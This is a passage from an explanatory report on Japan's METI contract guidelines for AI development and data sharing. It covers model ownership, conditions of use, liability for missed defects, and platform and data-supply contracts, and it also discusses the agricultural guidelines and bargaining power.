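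Under the model development agreement, the parties decide when they sign whether the vendor, the manufacturer or both jointly will own the copyright. Kakinuma explains that Article 16 covers copyright, while Article 17 covers other rights, such as patents, and gives them to whichever side creates the invention. The articles differ because the parties know they will produce code but cannot know what they will invent.

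The learned parameters probably fall under neither article, because they are a long string of program-generated numbers that nobody owns in the usual sense. Yet they contain what the model has learned from the manufacturer's photographs. A manufacturer could win the entire copyright argument and still have no clear right to stop the vendor from reusing the parameters.

### Settling the dispute through conditions of use

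METI therefore advised firms to focus less on ownership and more on who may do what with each part. The manufacturer in the example needs to run the model, improve it and keep it away from competitors for a while, and it can do this without owning the model. The vendor needs to keep building inspection models for other customers. The vendor could hold the copyright, give the manufacturer free use of the model and agree not to supply a similar one to named competitors for, say, two years. METI suggested a similar solution for its own scratch-detection case, and noted that AI develops so quickly that a temporary restriction may be enough.

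Kakinuma goes further and argues that a firm with no rights in the model but unlimited permission to use it and pass it on is in practically the same position as an owner. Kakinuma acknowledges, however, that the vendor may later transfer its rights to someone else, and the manufacturer's permission may not bind the new owner. An amendment to the Copyright Act that took effect in October 2020 largely solved this problem for copyright licences, but not for parts that have no copyright, such as the parameters.

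Conditions of use can also settle disputes over data. If the vendor wants to combine the manufacturer's photographs with those of two competitors, an outright refusal leaves all three manufacturers with a weaker model. In a similar case about sales data, METI suggested that each company let its data be used only to improve a model for that purpose, and receive the improved versions in return.

Some customers worry that secrets will leak when the vendor reuses a model. In its draft, METI reassured them that a trained model generally retains few traces of the data. JEITA pointed out that secrecy is not the customer's only concern, and METI narrowed the passage in response. That change was wise, because even a model that reveals nothing about the manufacturer's photographs can help a competitor catch up. METI also limited its claim about traces to some training methods.

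Parties can still disagree over use after separating it from ownership. In the scenario for *利用契約書（AI）*, a later model contract for AI start-ups from the Japan Patent Office, a start-up and a maker of rehabilitation equipment have already divided the copyright in a system that detects falls in care homes. The maker then asks for exclusive use of the model because it supplied data and know-how. The same argument is made for ownership, but exclusivity is easier to negotiate because the parties can limit it by time, industry or price.

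Limits on the use of a trained model are harder to enforce. A vendor or customer can train the model further on new data, or use distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs, without needing its code or parameters. Because the new parameters differ from the old ones, METI thought that these methods would often not count as copying in law, and that a ban on using the model would not automatically cover them. Article 19 of the model agreement offers an express ban, but proving what someone did on their own computers is difficult. A time-limited restriction on selling similar products is easier to enforce but can raise problems under competition law.

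Under competition law, a large manufacturer may be abusing a superior bargaining position if it makes a small vendor hand over its rights merely because the manufacturer paid for the project. METI explained that the transfer is generally not a problem if the manufacturer pays properly for the rights, either separately or as part of a negotiated price.

### Who bears the loss from a missed defect

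Suppose the model has passed its test and is running in the factory. It misses a batch of scratched parts, the manufacturer ships them, and its customer claims ¥60 million (again an invented figure). The manufacturer must deal with that claim under its own sales contract, but how much it can recover from the vendor remains open.

Without a specific clause, the manufacturer would have to show that the vendor broke the development agreement and that the breach caused the loss. A breach is difficult to show because a model with a 95% target is expected to miss some scratches. Causation is also difficult, since the problem may come from how the vendor trained the model, the manufacturer's photographs or a camera that someone has since moved.

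The clauses that Kakinuma discusses lead to much the same result. Under Article 20, the manufacturer uses the model at its own risk, and the vendor pays nothing unless it is at fault or the parties have agreed otherwise. Article 22 limits damages to direct, actual and ordinary losses, and an optional cap limits them to the fee under the agreement. If the fee was ¥15 million and the vendor worked competently, the manufacturer bears the full ¥60 million loss. If the manufacturer can prove that the vendor carelessly labelled one kind of scratch as normal, it recovers at most ¥15 million under the cap and bears the other ¥45 million. Because each stage has its own agreement, what the manufacturer paid for the proof of concept does not seem to raise the cap.

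If a defective part injures someone, the victim may have a claim against the vendor, but only if the vendor was negligent and the injury was foreseeable. METI noted that a trained model by itself is not a product under Japan's Product Liability Act. If a company builds the model into a machine, the machine's manufacturer may be liable for harm the machine causes, and may try to recover what it pays from the vendor.

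JEITA criticised METI's statement that fault and causation are often unclear. It feared that customers would hesitate to sign if METI treated this as a given, and asked for examples of cases where the cause can be found. METI kept the statement in the final text, but acknowledged in a footnote elsewhere that mislabelled or badly managed data can sometimes explain a model's poor accuracy. JEITA had a point, because a manufacturer that requires the vendor to keep its labels, settings and test results is much more likely to find out what went wrong.

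METI did accept another of JEITA's suggestions, that payment terms should balance the interests of both sides. For example, the manufacturer could withhold part of the fee until the model has met a target in the factory. Such terms matter because leaving the loss with the manufacturer is reasonable only if it can reduce the risk, such as by having people check a sample of the parts. If the vendor sold the model to replace those people, capping the vendor's liability at the fee looks too generous.

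### How many firms used the guidelines

METI's evidence comes from an online survey of 91 people from 84 companies in January 2019. Seventy-nine respondents had heard of the guidelines, and 29 had used them in their work, for example as a basis for their own templates or when negotiating clauses. Of the 50 who knew of the guidelines but had not used them, 37 said they had not yet had a suitable contract. METI recruited the respondents through industry associations and companies, so awareness among Japanese firms generally was probably lower. The figures also cover both sections of the guidelines and give little indication of how often the clauses on AI ended up in signed agreements.

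Contract templates seem to help firms that know how to use them. For *企業において発生するデータの管理と活用に関する研究* (2018), Watanabe, the panel's chair, and colleagues surveyed firms about their use of data and received 562 valid responses. Firms that were good at using contract templates were more likely to get results from data, though well-organised firms may be better at both.

### What has dated

The AI Section dates largely from 2018. According to the revision history in METI's *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン 1.1版* (2019), the December 2019 changes concern the Data Section. The OECD's database entry *Contract Guidelines on Utilizing AI and Data (Version 1.1)* (2025) still listed version 1.1 in July 2025. Since April 2020, a reformed Civil Code has replaced liability for defects with liability for anything that does not conform to the contract. METI had anticipated this change in a footnote, but firms that copy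 clauses from 2018 should check the wording.

MIC and METI kept the contract guidelines separate from the AI Guidelines for Business, but gave the latter an Appendix 6, which MIC lists in English as "major precautions" for those who refer to the contract guidelines. One reason for caution is that the AI Section mostly assumes two parties, a vendor that trains a model and a customer that supplies the data. Today a vendor may adapt a large model that a third company trained on data neither the vendor nor the customer has seen. The vendor cannot transfer rights it does not hold, and it may know little more than the customer about the model's weaknesses.

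The manufacturer might instead subscribe to a ready-made inspection service. METI discussed such services in 2018 but wrote no model agreement for them. Its Checklist for AI Use and Development Contracts, published on 18 February 2025, partly fills this gap because it also covers firms that buy ready-made services. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the checklist has 37 items on what the customer provides and 29 on what it receives. The manufacturer would check whether the provider may use its photographs for other purposes or share them, who has rights in the results, and whether the provider guarantees anything about those results.

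The checklist is much easier for a small firm to use than the AI Section, which runs to more than 180 pages. But a small firm that finds an unfavourable term in a large provider's standard contract may have to accept it or go elsewhere. Baker McKenzie also notes that the checklist does not cover guarantees about the data the vendor itself used. This hardly mattered in the original example, because the photographs came from the manufacturer. With a ready-made service, the provider has usually chosen the training data, and the manufacturer has to ask about it without guidance from the checklist.

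## Contracts for supplying and sharing data

The Data Section of METI's contract guidelines covers deals in which firms trade data without commissioning any software. For example, a machine maker may want readings from its customers' factories, or shipbuilders, shipowners and ship operators may pool their records of ships and sea conditions. The section built on two narrower guides from 2015 and 2017.

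### Why nobody owns data

Under Japan's Civil Code, only physical things can have an owner. A firm can own the disk that holds its sensor readings but not the readings themselves. Other laws protect some data, but METI found large gaps. Copyright requires creative expression, which a temperature sensor does not produce, and it covers a database only if someone selected or organised the contents creatively. Patents rarely cover data. Trade secret law protects useful information that is not publicly known and that its holder manages as a secret. The recorded path of a cutting tool might qualify, since it shows how a factory makes its parts.

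Tort law adds little protection for data. In a 2011 case about North Korean films, the Supreme Court held that using a work outside copyright protection is not normally unlawful. METI thought that, by this reasoning, even copying an entire unprotected database would seldom be unlawful.

"Data ownership" has no legal definition in Japan. METI took it to mean either that a firm can lawfully access data and control its use in practice, or that a contract gives the firm rights against the other party. A clause that makes a manufacturer the "owner" of data binds only the parties who signed it. METI's *Guidance for Data Utilization* (2021) warns that if the contract contains no restriction, a recipient can pass the data on freely.

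METI also argued that data has little value until someone analyses it, so the right to use it should generally go to whoever can collect and use it in bulk, and the others should get a fair share of the profit. This makes sense for traffic data, because one car's movements reveal little about congestion. But it favours machine makers and platform operators over their customers, whose share of the profit depends on what they can negotiate. Some users of the earlier guides had already questioned the assumption that data ought to circulate.

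### Supplying data that one party already holds

The simplest contract covers data that one party undisputedly holds alone. For example, a manufacturer that has tested many versions of a product might sell the results to a firm that wants to shorten its own development.

The manufacturer can transfer the data outright, giving up all use of it and deleting its copies. More often it grants a licence and continues to use the data itself. Two firms can also license their data to each other. METI recommended stating in a licence that the recipient gets only the rights listed, because without ownership of data, a licence is easily confused with a transfer.

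After an outright transfer, the recipient may also use whatever it derives from the data. This is less clear under a licence. METI thought the recipient could usually use derived data, since the recipient's own work produced it, but that the supplier might also have a claim, for instance if someone could reconstruct the original data from the derived data. It advised the parties to define derived data and agree on who may use it. They can also leave the derived data with the recipient and give the supplier a percentage of the sales. A supplier that demands exclusive rights in everything the recipient derives may breach competition law.

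If the recipient pays for the data, the supplier is liable by law for data that does not conform to the contract. The supplier can exclude this liability, though probably not for defects it caused deliberately or through gross negligence. METI later advised recipients not to expect a guarantee of quality, but thought suppliers could promise that they are acting lawfully and have not falsified anything. Such a promise is a reasonable minimum, although a recipient that relies on the data for safety tests would need more.

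Sometimes neither side knows what the data is worth. METI suggested running a trial in such cases. For example, a convenience store chain could use the data to rearrange the shelves in a few shops and base the price on the increase in sales. When the contract ends, the recipient normally deletes the data, and the supplier can ask for a certificate of deletion.

### Sensor data from a customer's factory

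Ownership disputes are more likely when several parties create data together. In one of METI's examples, a machine maker fits sensors to the machine tools in a customer's factory. The maker planned how to install the sensors, chose what they record and analyses the readings, but the readings exist only because the customer runs the machines. The maker wants to use the readings for maintenance, for new products and for advice to other customers, and perhaps to sell statistics. The customer worries that the readings will reveal its production methods and how much it produces.

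METI advised the two firms to weigh what each contributed, how much skill the analysis takes and what each could lose. It offered no formula, because the answer varies by industry and type of data. An agreement along the lines it suggested might look like this:

| Issue | Possible agreement |
|---|---|
| Data covered | A catalogue of the sensors, their locations, what they record, the period and the format, with a rule for anything the catalogue omits |
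| Level of detail | Coarse enough to hide the customer's production methods |
| Purpose | Maintenance and the improvement of the maker's products |
| Derived data | The maker may use its analysis to serve this customer and develop new products, but not to advise the customer's competitors |
| Third parties | The maker may sell only statistics that combine many factories |
| Quality | The customer does not guarantee accuracy and is not liable for gaps when the machine stands idle |
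| Payment | A lower price for the machine |
| End of the contract | The maker deletes readings that contain secrets and may keep the rest; its duty of confidentiality continues |

Customers often do not know which readings the maker collects, so the catalogue may matter most to them. The wording of the purpose matters more to the maker, because if the contract mentions only maintenance, the maker may break it by using the readings to improve another model, or by giving them to a third party even with the customer's secrets removed.

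A price reduction can be a reasonable substitute for a share of the revenue, because the shares can be tiny. Suppose, with invented figures, that the maker earns ¥20 million a year from statistics on 400 factories and sets aside 10% for them. Each factory would receive ¥5,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of calculating the payment.

The ban on advising competitors protects the customer's know-how but blocks one of the maker's main plans. METI therefore offered an alternative in which each customer lets the maker use its data to advise the others and benefits from their data in return. This works best among customers whose factories are similarly efficient. The customer with the most efficient factory gains the least from the exchange even though its data helps the others most, so it has good reason to refuse or ask for a discount.

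### Sharing data through a platform

When many firms share data, separate contracts between all of them become impractical. On a platform, each firm instead contracts with an operator, which collects the data, often analyses it, and supplies data or services to the users. Many firms are both suppliers and users, and they tend to want other firms' data while being cautious about sharing their own.

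The operator can manage this conflict by controlling who sees which data, for example by withholding a firm's data from competitors but supplying it to firms in another industry. It must not give users broader rights than it received from suppliers. Users usually join to get derived data, so METI treated it as part of the permitted use, but recommended considering a separate clause on what users create from it. METI thought profit sharing was often unworkable because nobody can trace each supplier's contribution.

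The supplier normally has no contract with the data's users, so if a user misuses the data, the supplier must ask the operator to act. Firms therefore need to trust the operator, and METI suggested using an independent company or a joint venture as operator where neutrality matters. Competitors that exchange prices or production volumes through an operator may also be forming a cartel under competition law, even if they never speak to one another.

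METI wrote model contracts for the other two situations but only a list of points for platforms, because platforms vary too much. It has since written model terms for platforms too. METI's *モデル規約・モデル規約解説活用ガイドの概要* (2026), an overview of a guide to these terms, describes their development from terms for tracking the carbon footprint of car batteries in 2024 to a version for infrastructure management in 2025. The April 2026 guide helps firms adapt the terms to other uses.

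The guide also has a version in which suppliers and users contract directly with each other, which should make it easier for a supplier to act against misuse. In its sample clauses, the supplier guarantees that it obtained and supplied the data lawfully, but not that the data is accurate or complete. After a supplier leaves, users may keep using its data on the existing terms for an agreed period, but must then delete it unless the law requires them to use it. METI warns against letting suppliers on a platform set very detailed conditions on purposes and recipients, because users then cannot treat the platform's data as a single resource.

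### Version 1.1 and data shared with limited access

A contract does not bind outsiders, so if a member of a data platform leaks the data to another firm, the operator can sue only the member for breach of contract. Data that a platform sells to many members may also fail to qualify as a trade secret. Parliament addressed this in May 2018 by amending the Unfair Competition Prevention Act to protect "shared data with limited access". The amendment took effect on 1 July 2019, and METI revised the Data Section that December to reflect the change.

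To qualify, data must meet several conditions:

- The holder supplies it to specific recipients as a business, or intends to do so repeatedly.
- The holder has accumulated enough of it electronically for the collection to have value.
- The holder controls access electronically, for example with passwords. Blocking copying alone is not enough.
- It is technical or business information, and the holder does not manage it as a secret.

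The protection does not apply to data that is the same as data freely available to the public.

A platform that sells sea-condition data to members with passwords would probably qualify. If a thief or hacker takes the data, the operator can seek an injunction and damages. It can do the same against a member that breaches its duties and discloses the data for unfair gain or to cause harm, and against a firm that acquires the data knowing of that disclosure. A firm that learns of the disclosure only after acquiring the data can still use it, but can pass it on only within the terms of its purchase.

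The protection is narrower than ownership. It carries no criminal penalties, and only the contract covers a leak caused by a member's carelessness. A contract that bans recipients from passing the data on also helps the data qualify for protection, because the ban shows that the holder supplies it only to chosen recipients. METI recommends digital watermarks because a holder may struggle to prove that leaked data came from its own collection.

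Version 1.1 appears to be the latest edition of the Data Section, but its account of the law is out of date. In that account, the Act's protection for shared data with limited access excludes all data that the holder manages as a secret. Data that a firm kept secret but that others already knew might therefore qualify neither as a trade secret nor as shared data with limited access. Under an amendment in force since April 2024, the Act excludes only actual trade secrets from this protection. METI updated its separate *Guidelines on Shared Data with Limited Access* (2019) in February 2024, and firms can find the current conditions there.

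### The agricultural guidelines

Farm records of soil, weather and treatment can reveal how a skilled grower produces a better crop. The Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries explains in its slides *農業分野におけるＡＩ・データに関する契約ガイドラインについて* that fear of exposing this know-how and the lack of clear rules discouraged farmers from supplying data. The ministry published its own data contract guidelines in December 2018 and combined them with guidance on AI in March 2020.

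The agriculture ministry adopted METI's three types of contract and added model contracts and examples from farming. It expected most farmers to contract with a tractor maker or software vendor, which would then contract with a platform. It expected only a few farmers with good knowledge of IT to deal with the platform directly. A farmer who contracts through a vendor and wants to keep data from rival growers must therefore have that restriction written into the vendor's contract, and the vendor must include it in its own contract with the platform.

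Farming also differs from industry because growers often share know-how within a local producers' group that is not a legal entity, so one member who supplies data may give away what the whole group knows. The ministry explained that the results of publicly funded AI projects may be restricted to a particular growing area. At the request of members of its expert panel, the ministry's guidance also included a checklist for farmers and a choice for farmers about whether to supply data when they use an AI service.

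According to their revision history, the ministry's data guidelines received only formal changes in March 2024, such as corrected references to the privacy law. Other sectors have adapted the approach. METI issued *データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン 産業保安版 第2版* (2019) for industrial plant safety data. Fisheries had guidelines for two-party contracts, and in October 2022 the NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting was preparing, for an expert panel, an addition on platforms.

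This shows that other officials found the three types useful, but it does not show that farmers or fishers sign better contracts. In METI's January 2019 survey, some respondents said they had used the contract guidelines to study the debate on data ownership or to decide what to put in a data catalogue. The respondents worked for companies, so their answers provide little evidence about individual farmers.

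### Unequal bargaining power

The party that gains most from clear terms is often least able to insist on them. In one METI example, a manufacturer hints at future orders to make a small software developer give up all rights to use the data from a project. In another, a manufacturer makes a small mould maker hand over its drawings. Both could be an abuse of a superior bargaining position, as could forced transfers of rights in AI software, and the law on subcontracting may also apply.

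METI hoped the Data Section would narrow the gap in knowledge, and asked large companies to negotiate with small ones on as equal a footing as possible. A small supplier that understands the problem can at least ask for a catalogue or a narrower purpose. But if it depends on one manufacturer, it still has no other customer to turn to, and it may be afraid to complain to the authorities.

The problem evidently persisted. In July, the periodical *CODE* (2026) reported that the Japan Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had released a guideline and contract template on fair dealings in intellectual property, know-how and data, jointly with the patent office and the government's agency for smaller businesses. The Commission's involvement matters because it can order a company to stop abusing its position, whereas METI's contract guidelines are only advisory.
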